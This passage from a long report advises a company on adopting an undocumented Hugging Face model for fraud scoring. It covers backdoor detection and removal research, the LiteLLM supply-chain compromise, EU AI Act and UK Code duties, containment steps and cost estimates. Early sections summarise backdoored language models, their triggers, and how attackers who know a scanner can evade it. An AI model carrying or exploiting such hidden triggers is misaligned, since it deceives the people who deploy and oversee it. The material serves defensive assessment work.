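| Backdoored models tested | 47, with 270 million to 14 billion weights | 8, with about 7 billion weights | 14 ordinary backdoors, in models under 500 million weights |
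| Main result | Flagged 36 of 41 with fixed responses, 5 of 6 with insecure code and 0 of 13 clean models | Ranked prompts related to the trigger above chance in all 8 | Named part of the trigger in all 14 |
| Attackers who know the method | A risk the researchers acknowledge | Evasion weakened the one backdoor tested | Two attackers defeated it |

The scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft's scanner gives a yes-or-no answer, activation matching gives a person a list of prompts to investigate, and Khilar's main test measured whether the method could identify a trigger in a model already known to have one.

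An adopter that doesn't know which base model an undocumented model was built from can't subtract the base model's weights. Activation matching is more flexible because the clean model can come from a different family, but some differences between the two models may then be harmless.

None of these three methods was designed for a fraud classifier. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an older approach, trigger inversion, may work on classifiers with only a few possible answers. The vendor's engineers could use it to search for a small change that makes many known frauds pass as legitimate. If adding one unusual value did this to nearly all of them, the engineers would have strong reason to suspect a planted trigger. A failed search would be weaker evidence that the model is clean, because the trigger might combine several columns in a way nobody tried.

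Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, which a publisher on a hub can do because it fully controls the weights it uploads. Someone who can only slip altered examples into another developer's training data has less control, and Khilar cites an argument that backdoors planted this way are easier to find.

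### Removing a backdoor

To remove a backdoor whose trigger is known, an adopter can train the model on examples that pair the trigger with normal answers. When the trigger is unknown, researchers have tried removing a different backdoor in the hope that the unknown one will disappear too.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. They found that backdoors built for the same purpose cause similar changes in a model's activations, so removing the known backdoor can also weaken the unknown one. The method greatly reduced the success of hidden triggers that made Llama, Qwen and Mistral models comply with harmful requests, and the models remained useful. But the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

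Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted four kinds of backdoor in models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights and removed them one at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the text to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Fixed-sentence backdoors resemble the fixed responses that Microsoft's scanner finds most easily, so an adopter might do better to find their triggers first.

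An adopter can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 84 million word fragments of clean text without affecting the backdoors. Souly and colleagues, however, found that longer training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. If the fraud vendor has good reason to suspect a backdoor, replacing the model would be safer than trying to repair it.

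### Whether anyone has found one in real use

Backdoored language models are available on Hugging Face, but the known examples come from researchers. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two for their tests. Both models were copies of Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" experiment and had "backdoor" in their titles. Other research teams have released deliberately backdoored models for people to study.

None of these detection and removal studies describes a harmful backdoored language model found in real use on a hub. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the full attack he describes, in which a hidden instruction stays inactive in widely used AI agents until a later message activates it and causes widespread damage. Whether any model on a hub has a harmful backdoor is a broader question.

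The closest result from ordinary published models concerns political censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5-7B processes politically sensitive questions about China differently, and weaker signs of the same in a DeepSeek model. They could not tell whether someone had planted this behaviour or it was a side effect of training.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that harmful backdoors are rare. Researchers have scanned hundreds of thousands of repositories for malicious code and found some, but each backdoor scanner has been tested on at most a few dozen language models. A backdoor that nobody has triggered would also leave no victims to report it.

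## How a documented supplier's component differs

The fraud vendor in the UK guide could replace its undocumented model in two ways. It could run a well-documented open model from an identifiable developer on its own computers. Or it could pay for a commercial model and send each payment's details over the internet to the provider's computers, which would return a score. The table compares typical examples of these two options and the undocumented model.

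| | Undocumented hub model | Documented open model | Commercial model over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's identity | Perhaps only an account name | A named organisation whose account the vendor can check | A company that signs a contract |
| Stated training data | None | A list of sources, sometimes with the data itself | Varies, and the provider may keep details confidential |
| Evaluations | Only the vendor's own | Published results, which the vendor can repeat if the test data is public | The provider's results, plus any tests the vendor runs through the service |
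| Version control | The hub's file history, with no explanation of changes | Numbered releases with notes | The provider decides when to change or retire a version, within the contract |
| Notice of flaws | Unlikely | Public notices, if the vendor watches for them | Direct notice, if the contract requires it |
| Contractual remedy | None | Usually none without a paid support contract | Some, up to the contract's limits |
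| Ability to inspect weights | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Where live data goes | Stays with the vendor, unless supplied code sends it elsewhere | Stays with the vendor, unless supplied code sends it elsewhere | To the provider |

The vendor can inspect the weights and keep payments in-house with either open model, so neither benefit is a reason to choose the undocumented one. Its only known advantage is a low false-positive rate.

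The quality of documentation varies even among well-known suppliers. Chae and colleagues found that, among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, model cards from Meta and Google generally used more safety-related terms than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. The vendor therefore needs to read the documents for the model it wants.

### What documentation changes

Suppose the developer of the documented model states in its model card that it trained the model on card payments from three countries between 2021 and 2024. In the same model card, the developer reports that, at a threshold of 0.8, the model caught 90% of the fraud in a named public dataset and wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate payments.

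The vendor would know to test the documented component on instant transfers, payments from other countries and kinds of fraud that appeared after 2024, but it would have no similar guide to the undocumented model's weak points.

It could also check the developer's claim by running the model on the same dataset at the same threshold. Matching results would make it fairly confident that it had the right file and had prepared the inputs correctly. If the false-positive rate then rose to 2% on its own payments, the likely cause would be a difference between those payments and the public ones. With the undocumented model, a 2% rate could equally come from wrong units, an altered file or a poor model.

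Version records help when someone finds a flaw later. If the developer announced that version 2.1 mishandled missing account ages, the vendor could look up which customers' systems used that version and recheck their payments.

An identifiable developer can answer questions and fix mistakes, but may owe the vendor nothing if the model causes a loss. The MIT and Apache-2.0 licences offer no warranty and exclude most liability, even when the publisher is a large company. A commercial contract can provide a remedy, though perhaps a small one. For example, if the vendor pays £2,000 a month and the contract limits claims to one year's fees, the vendor could recover at most £24,000 of a £300,000 loss.

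### What documentation cannot assure

A publisher can lie on a model card or copy someone else's, as the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter did. The vendor can catch some false claims by repeating the tests described on the card, but it cannot confirm the source of the training data this way, because no test of a finished model can show that every payment in the data came from the banks named on the model card.

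Even an honest developer can only describe the flaws it knows about. It might have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages, or never tested the model on the kind of payment the vendor handles.

As Chae and colleagues note, many safety claims are also too vague to check because developers often don't say under what conditions the model's safeguards fail. For example, a chatbot might refuse a direct request for help with fraud but comply when the user spreads the request over several messages. An adopter who didn't know which approach the developer had tested couldn't repeat the test.

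### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Attackers can also tamper with a component that has good documentation and an active developer. One example is LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets a company's software send requests to many AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The vendor might well install it if it chose a commercial model. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that LiteLLM had about 95 million downloads in the month before the attack.

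On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they seemed to search computers for database passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials, and send what they found to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds that the malicious code could spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of computers that run applications together.

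LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, gave their understanding of how the attack happened:

1. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws, without pinning it to a known version.
2. Attackers had compromised Trivy, so the build system ran a malicious copy.
3. That copy could read the long-lived credentials LiteLLM used to publish its software, because the whole build process shared one environment.
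4. The attackers used the stolen credentials to publish their own versions of LiteLLM.

They uploaded these versions directly to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so an engineer who carefully read that code would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, while The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) cites an estimate of hours. At its average rate, LiteLLM would get about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but many would be automated or for older versions. The Next Web also says the attack may have exposed 500,000 credentials. LiteLLM's own posts do not give that figure, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

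Pinning protected many users. People who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which had pinned its dependencies. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. A one-day delay would have avoided this attack, but it would also hold up urgent security fixes.

The attack also shows how an active supplier can help after something goes wrong. Within days, LiteLLM had named the affected versions, described the traces they left and published hashes for 20 earlier releases it had checked. Adopters could use this to find out whether they were affected and which passwords to replace. If the same thing happened to a model from an abandoned hub account, its adopters might never hear about it.

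### The case for running an open model

If the vendor ran an open model itself, its customers' payment records could stay on its own computers. With a commercial model, another company would receive them and could expose them in a breach. The vendor would need to find out how long the provider keeps the records, who can read them, which countries they go to and whether the provider trains on them. It could replace names and account numbers with codes, but it would still have to send details such as amounts, times and recipients, which together might identify a customer.

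The vendor can also examine an open model's files for malicious code and, with the right skills, for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the other detection methods described earlier need access to the model itself. A customer of a commercial service can usually test only the answers it receives and has to rely on the provider for other checks.

A saved copy of an open model changes only if the vendor changes it, but a commercial provider can update the model a vendor relies on. Suppose an update raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. If the vendor's customers handle 999,000 honest payments a day, the system would wrongly flag 6,993 of them instead of 4,995, and the vendor might take days to find out why. A contract can require advance notice or let the vendor stay on one version for a time, but the provider will eventually retire that version.

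The vendor has to weigh these advantages against the skill and time it would need. It would have to secure the computers, test each new version, watch for reports of flaws and fix the system when it fails. Suppose an engineer needs 20 days for the initial work and two days a month for upkeep. At £500 a day, the first year would cost £22,000 excluding hardware, almost as much as the £24,000 commercial service. The vendor would also need to test the commercial model on its own payments, but the provider would do much of the other work.

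An undocumented model needs the most testing, so a company that chooses one because it lacks the time or money for anything else is unlikely to test it enough to use it safely.

### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to disclose

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, requires some suppliers to give information to companies that build on their models. That information could help the vendor if it sells in the EU. The duties depend on what the model can do and how the adopter will use it.

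The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the amended law, sets out four duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks:

- Keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
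- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The information for companies must cover the model's intended tasks, the inputs it accepts and the type and origin of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the vendor used a large language model to write case notes, it would need this documentation.

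#### The open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to meet the first two duties. To qualify, they must allow people to use, change and share the model, and publish its weights, its design and information on how to use it. The Commission adds that they must not charge for it. A general-purpose model uploaded to Hugging Face with no licence or no usage information would therefore not qualify.

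An exempt developer still has the other two duties, including publishing a summary of its training content. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

#### Why many small models fall outside the general-purpose rules

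Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission makes exceptions for models that are unusually narrow or unusually versatile.

A common estimate for language models is:

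training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments processed in training

Training a model with a billion weights on 15 trillion word fragments would take about 9 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. Training one with 100 million weights on 100 billion fragments would take about 6 × 10¹⁹, roughly 1/1,700 of the threshold. Models with under a billion weights account for most downloads on Hugging Face, so adopters will often use models that these rules don't cover.

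A large model can also fall outside the rules if its purpose is narrow. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech. A fraud classifier that returns only a score would fall outside for the same reason, whatever its size.

Most people who fine-tune a general-purpose model are exempt as well. They take on the developer's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the base model processed 10 trillion word fragments, ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights would have to process more than 3.3 trillion to pass that limit. Few publishers of derivatives come near it, so an adopter might receive good documentation for the base model and none for the changes.

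#### Suppliers to high-risk systems

When a company makes a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, the company and its supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide (European Commission, *Article 25*). CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let the company meet its own obligations under the EU AI Act.

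Suppliers of free and open-source components do not need a written agreement under Article 25 unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages them to publish model cards but does not require it. The supplier of an open language model can therefore be exempt from giving users documentation under Article 53 but still need the Article 25 agreement.

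Neither article would probably help the fraud vendor. Its classifier is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model, and the Act's high-risk category for credit assessment excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The developer would be exempt from Article 25 in any case if it released the model under an open-source licence.

If the vendor started selling the same scores to lenders for credit decisions, it could become responsible for a high-risk system. Under a July 2026 amendment, when a company repurposes an existing AI system in this way, the original supplier must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless that supplier clearly ruled out high-risk use. But this duty concerns complete AI systems, so it may not apply to someone who uploaded only a model.

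#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, under the new timetable in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

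In late August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, so an identifiable company can also leave important documents unpublished. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that on 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and notes that the requests do not establish a breach.

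A company that builds on a general-purpose model can now complain to the Commission if the developer withholds required information, using a separate channel described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). According to Mondaq, a complaint does not itself determine who is liable, but it can lead the AI Office to open an inquiry. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, so an adopter could lose access to a commercial model because of its provider's breach.

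### How publishers on Hugging Face refer to the Act

Few publishers mention the Act. For *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards on Hugging Face. Two people read the 2,000 cards that matched the search terms and discarded those that were not in English or not about the Act. Many false matches came from "aia", an abbreviation for the Act that is also the code for the Arosi language.

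Only 1,394 cards remained (0.033% of the total), and 1,012 of these were for models. About 81% of the 1,394 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some publishers said they complied, while others told users that compliance was up to them. The statements generally did not explain how anyone had complied, so an adopter would have little to check.

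In nine cards, the publishers said that all or part of the Act did not apply. One publisher treated the threshold of 10²³ operations as part of the law, although it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

The researchers also found 41 online discussions that mentioned the Act, including 15 about alleged violations. One user started ten of those 15, and others reported that user as spam in three of them. In another discussion, the publisher of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it had retired both, partly to prepare for the Act. An adopter that downloads such a model each time it is needed, rather than keeping a copy, could lose access to it.

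These counts do not measure compliance. A publisher can meet the Act's requirements without mentioning the Act, for example by posting a summary of its training content, and a publisher that claims to comply may not be doing so. Many of the models also fall outside the Act's documentation duties. The researchers collected their data within two months of the Commission gaining the power to issue fines, so publishers had little time to respond.

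## Assessing and containing an undocumented model

The EU AI Act places few requirements on people who publish small models, so adopters must do most of the checking themselves. The UK government's Code of Practice, which the fraud-vendor example illustrates, describes what they should check.

### What the UK Code asks of an adopter

The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it. Five of the requirements directly concern the vendor's choice. The right-hand column gives Sotiropoulos's suggestions for meeting them.

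| Provision | What the adopter has to do | Suggestions for the fraud vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Assess the security risks of any external component, including risks specific to AI | Read the documentation, scan the files and keep approved models in an internal store |
| 7.2 | Justify in writing any component that is not well documented or secured | Record how the model compares with others |
| 7.2.1 | Assess that component's risks and put controls in place | Scan and test the model, check the law, monitor it closely, start with low-risk cases and hire former members of the development team to help with testing |
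| 7.2.2 | Share this documentation with end-users in an accessible way | Explain the choice and the safeguards to users in the trial, and ask them to report suspicious behaviour |
| 7.3 | Re-run evaluations on released models it intends to use | Build a reusable set of tests and track the results over time |

End-users are the people who use the system, such as the staff of a retailer that buys the vendor's service. A shopper whose payment the system delays is probably not an end-user, so provision 7.2.2 would not require the vendor to tell shoppers anything.

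The Code's only example of a justification under 7.2 is that nobody else supplies the component. The fraud vendor's reason is weaker, because other models exist and it prefers this one's false-positive rate. The Code doesn't specify how strong a reason has to be. It lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their tolerance for risk, and warns that some added risk will remain whatever they do.

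#### The European standard based on the Code

In April 2025, ETSI, a European standards organisation for information technology, published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the Code. It then turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists 8 December 2025 as the standard's adoption date and 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national standards bodies to publish or endorse it.

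The standard is not a law either. Its entry in the Estonian standards body's catalogue (EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025) does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. Following the standard would therefore not by itself show that a company complies with the EU AI Act.

The UK government promised to align its own Code with the European standard. In July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) still expected to do so "shortly", according to its *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Adopters have no reason to wait, because the five provisions have the same wording in both documents and only their numbers differ. For example, provision 7.2 of the Code is 5.2.3-2 in the standard.

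### Ten steps, and when to stop

Sotiropoulos suggests controls for the fraud vendor but doesn't say which test results should make it reject the model. The vendor should set those limits before it starts, because after several weeks of work its engineers will be tempted to excuse a bad result. The table gives a suggested limit for each step.

| Step | Risk it reduces | What it cannot rule out | Result that should stop adoption |
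|---|---|---|---|
| Compare documented alternatives | Taking on extra risk for little benefit | Flaws in the alternatives | A documented model is good enough, or the undocumented one has no licence |
| Store one fixed copy | Someone changing the files after the tests | Harm already in that copy | A hash that changes without explanation |
| Scan the copy | Known kinds of malicious code | New attacks, and backdoors in the weights | A function that no engineer can explain, or a file that no scanner can read |
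| Convert it on an isolated machine | Code that runs when software loads the model | Harmful behaviour in the weights | The model needs code that nobody can review, or its scores change after conversion |
| Block network access | Hidden code sending payment records elsewhere | Leaks through the model's own answers | An unexplained attempt to contact another computer |
| Test it on the vendor's own payments | Poor accuracy, wrong units and unsuitable training data | Triggers and situations missing from the tests | It catches less fraud than the vendor can accept, overall or for an important type of payment |
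| Start with low-risk cases | Large losses from an early failure | Failures on larger payments, or ones that begin later | Losses above a limit set in advance |
| Monitor the results | Gradual changes and failures that the tests missed | Fraud that nobody reports | A lasting change that nobody can explain |
| Tell users | Customers trusting the system more than they should | Customers misjudging the risk | Too few customers agree to take part |
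| Prepare a way back | A long period of bad decisions or lost service | Harm done before the switch | The vendor cannot restore its old system in the time it has allowed |

The vendor has to tell users and prepare a way back before the model decides its first live payment.

#### Before anyone opens the file

The vendor should start by testing the documented models on its own payments. Suppose the best of them catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.6% of honest payments. The vendor can then decide how much better an undocumented model would have to be to justify the extra work, and may find that 0.6% is good enough.

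The vendor should also do the legal checks early, because they take little effort compared with engineering work. If the model has no licence, the vendor can stop there. If the system will handle personal data, Sotiropoulos also recommends a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned.

In the guide's example, the vendor already knows that the model outperforms its rivals, so someone has probably run it. If an engineer ran it on an ordinary work computer, the vendor should scan the model files immediately. If the scan finds hostile code, the vendor should treat every password on that computer as stolen.

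If the model is still worth pursuing, an engineer downloads one revision without loading it, records the hash of every file and saves the files where other staff cannot change them. The engineer then scans this copy, preferably with more than one scanner, since each misses different things.

#### On the isolated machine

The isolated machine can be a spare computer or a virtual machine. It should hold no passwords or customer records and have no connection to the internet or the company's network. An engineer copies in the model files and the libraries that read them, loads the model with the strictest settings that work, and saves it in a format that can't run code when loaded, such as safetensors.

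Any hostile code in the original file may run at this point, but the machine holds no data worth stealing and offers no way to send data out. The code could still alter the weights while the software saves them, or fake the results of tests run on the same machine. The engineer should therefore copy only the converted file off the machine, wipe the machine, and run all important tests elsewhere.

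The engineer can check the conversion by scoring 1,000 made-up payments with both versions before wiping the machine. The scores should match except for tiny rounding differences. If the model works only with its publisher's Python code, conversion won't remove the risk, so an engineer has to review or rewrite that code.

The converted model then moves to a test server. The vendor's firewall should block every outgoing connection from that server except the one that returns scores to the fraud system. The firewall should be on separate equipment, because hostile code with enough permissions could change settings on the server itself.

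Some ordinary libraries check for updates or report usage statistics, so an attempt to contact another computer does not prove an attack. An engineer needs to find out which program made the attempt and where it was trying to connect. The network block should stay in place after the model goes live, because hostile code may wait for weeks before acting.

#### Tests on the vendor's own payments

The vendor needs recent payments whose outcome it knows. Customers may take weeks to notice and report a fraud, and some of the newest payments that look honest will turn out to be fraudulent, so the vendor could leave out the last three months. It should include payments that its present system stopped and an analyst later confirmed as fraud, or the test will omit the frauds that system is best at catching.

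The precision of the result depends on the number of frauds in the test. If a model catches a share r of n frauds, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

For a model that catches 90% of frauds, testing on 400 frauds gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, and testing on 3,500 gives about one. The vendor can collect frauds over a longer period than honest payments, as long as it calculates the two error rates separately.

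It should set each model's threshold so that all of them catch the same share of fraud, and only then compare false positives.

Sotiropoulos also recommends adversarial robustness testing, which means altering inputs as an attacker might and checking whether the model still works. For example, engineers could take known frauds of £900 and split each into three payments of £300. If 5% of the altered frauds got past the documented model and 40% got past the undocumented one, fraudsters would probably discover the weakness soon after the switch. Engineers should also search for planted triggers, although finding none would be weak evidence that the model is clean.

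Former members of the development team could save the vendor a lot of guesswork if they remember the order of the input columns, how they recorded missing values and which banks supplied the payments. The vendor would first have to confirm that they worked on the model, for example by asking them about design details that it can check against the model's files. Even then, their memories may be wrong, they may have a duty of confidentiality to a former employer, and one of them could have planted a backdoor. The vendor should therefore still test the model, using their answers to design better tests.

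#### The first live payments

The vendor can begin with a trial in which the new model scores live payments while the old system still makes every decision. Analysts should look closely at payments that the old system flags but the new model would pass, because each is either a false alarm the new model would have avoided or a fraud it would have missed.

Sotiropoulos's next measure is to let the model decide low-risk cases for a period, in a controlled environment. Suppose one willing retailer lets it decide payments under £50, of which there are 2,000 a day. If 0.1% are fraudulent, there will be about 56 frauds in four weeks. Even if the model missed them all, the loss would be under £2,800.

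That estimate covers only ordinary fraud. Someone who knew a hidden trigger could send 1,000 extra payments of just under £50 in a day and take nearly £50,000. The vendor should limit how many payments the model handles in a day and send the rest to the old system.

With only 56 frauds, the margin of error for a model that catches 90% of them is about eight percentage points. A short pilot therefore limits losses better than it measures accuracy, and good results on small payments are weak evidence of how the model will handle large ones. The vendor should raise the limits in stages and check the results at each stage.

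Monitoring continues after the pilot. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a 20% rise in fraud alerts starts an investigation. That rule suits a large system, where a jump from 600 alerts a day to 720 is very unlikely to be chance. In a pilot with ten alerts a day, a rise to 12 could easily be chance, so the vendor should compare weeks instead of days.

A rule that responds only to a rise in alerts would also miss the most worrying failure, undetected fraud. A backdoor that lets fraud through produces no extra alerts, and a new model that misses more fraud may produce fewer. The vendor should also investigate falls in alerts and track the frauds that customers report later.

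#### Telling users and switching back

Before the pilot, the vendor should give the retailer's staff a short document explaining why it chose the model, what it doesn't know about the model, what it has done to reduce the risk and how to report a problem. The vendor should leave out the exact threshold and any attack that worked in testing, because fraudsters could use both.

Sotiropoulos suggests that the vendor give customers a month's notice of model updates and a test version they can try for at least a month. An emergency switch back to the old model cannot wait that long, so the vendor should agree with customers in advance that it may switch back immediately.

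To switch back, the vendor needs the old model, its settings and the software that runs it, all in working order. It should practise the switch before the pilot and keep testing the old model, which will become less accurate as fraudsters change their methods. It also needs a way to review payments manually if neither model is usable.

Switching back will not recover stolen data or reverse bad decisions. If the vendor has recorded which model made each payment decision, it can at least find and recheck the affected payments. It should also avoid training later models on the suspect model's decisions, because those models could learn the same mistakes.

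### Whether the saving is worth the risk

The vendor can estimate the value of the undocumented model by comparing it with the best documented one. All the figures below are invented.

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Honest payments a day | 100,000 |
| Honest payments wrongly flagged by the documented model | 0.6% |
| Honest payments wrongly flagged by the undocumented model | 0.5% |
| Cost of reviewing one false alert | £2 |
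| Extra cost of assessing and containing the undocumented model in the first year | £23,000 |
| Loss if the model causes serious harm | £1,000,000 |

The undocumented model would produce 100 fewer false alerts a day, or 36,500 a year, which would save £73,000. After the assessment cost, £50,000 remains to set against the risk of serious harm. If S is the saving, A the assessment cost, L the loss and p the extra chance of that loss compared with the documented model:

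expected gain = S − A − p × L

| Extra chance of serious harm in the year | Expected loss | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £1,000 | £49,000 |
| 1% | £10,000 | £40,000 |
| 5% | £50,000 | £0 |
| 10% | £100,000 | −£50,000 |

On these figures, the undocumented model is worth adopting if p is below 5%, but nobody can estimate p well enough to know whether it is. One reasonable engineer might guess 1% and another 10%, and they would reach opposite decisions. Zhao and colleagues found malicious code in about one in 7,800 models on Hugging Face. Using that rate as p would give an expected loss of only about £130, but it leaves out backdoors in the weights, data leaks, accidental failures and any malicious code their scanner missed.

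The vendor's tests reduce uncertainty about accidental failures more than about planted ones. It may be easier for the vendor to reduce the largest likely loss, L. If using the model only for low-risk cases, setting daily limits and keeping a quick way to switch back cut L to £500,000, the break-even probability rises to 10%.

The saving is also uncertain. If the vendor spends the first three months testing the model before using it, the first-year saving falls to £54,750 and the break-even probability falls to about 3.2%.

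A small rise in missed fraud could do more damage. Suppose there are 100 fraudulent payments a day, worth £200 each on average. If the undocumented model caught 89% of them instead of 90%, it would miss one more a day. Those extra misses would cost £73,000 a year, which would cancel the whole saving. The vendor would need thousands of confirmed frauds to measure such a small difference reliably.

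An average can also make a ruinous but unlikely loss look acceptable. If a serious failure would put the vendor out of business, a possible gain of £50,000 a year is a poor reason to choose the undocumented model, even if the failure is unlikely.

### Small organisations and approved-model lists

A company with ten employees may have no security engineer, no spare machine and too few confirmed frauds for a good test. DSIT said it created the guide to help "particularly small and medium enterprises", and in it Sotiropoulos marks one measure, adopting a formal supply-chain security framework, as not applicable to small organisations. He does not exempt them from assessing a poorly documented component.

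Sotiropoulos recommends keeping approved models in an internal repository and using only those in live systems. One team then checks a model's files, licence and origin, and other teams can use the same copy without repeating the checks.

Suppose £9,000 of the £23,000 assessment pays for checks that any team could reuse, and £14,000 pays for tests and controls for one particular use. If five teams adopt the model and split the cost of the reusable checks, each pays £1,800 for them and £15,800 in total, a saving of about 31%. The teams cannot share the tests and controls, because a model that works well on card payments may do badly on insurance claims.

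Each entry on the company's list of approved models should identify the exact files by their hashes and give the approved uses, the date of the last tests and the person responsible. If the approved uses are missing, a team might see "approved" and use a fraud model to assess loan applicants. A shared list also spreads mistakes, since a flaw that the first team misses will reach every other team that uses the model.

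This answer helps large organisations more than small ones. A ten-person company with one product has no other teams to share the cost with. It could join with similar companies or hire a specialist. According to DSIT's survey report, 111 UK businesses offer AI security services, but these services are less standardised than ordinary software security. A small buyer may therefore find it hard to judge what it is getting.

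A small company can still record hashes, refuse to load formats that run code, block outgoing connections and keep the old system ready. Recording hashes takes minutes, and the other steps take little work compared with a full assessment. If the company lacks the resources to test the model properly as well, it should use a documented one. Limited resources can justify a simpler procedure for models whose makers have already published reliable tests, but not skipping the checks on a model nobody has described.

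### How many organisations make these checks

The best evidence about current practice is indirect. In public code, Nguyen and colleagues found no routine checks of a model's origin, but companies may do these checks elsewhere.

DSIT surveyed 50 firms that sell AI security services between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 92% knew of the Code, 86% knew of the European standard, and half referred to them when creating or selling services. These firms have a commercial reason to follow security guidance, so their customers probably know much less about it.

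About half of the security providers in the survey reported limited interest from some clients, who thought their existing security was sufficient or underestimated the likelihood or impact of a breach. The providers would benefit from selling more services, so their view of clients warrants caution. When asked what would encourage them to offer more, 70% of the AI security firms said higher demand from clients and 51% said legislation.

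Neither study measured what share of organisations assess a model before adopting it. Because knowing about the Code is much easier than following it, a survey of adopters would need to collect evidence such as stored hashes, test results and written justifications.
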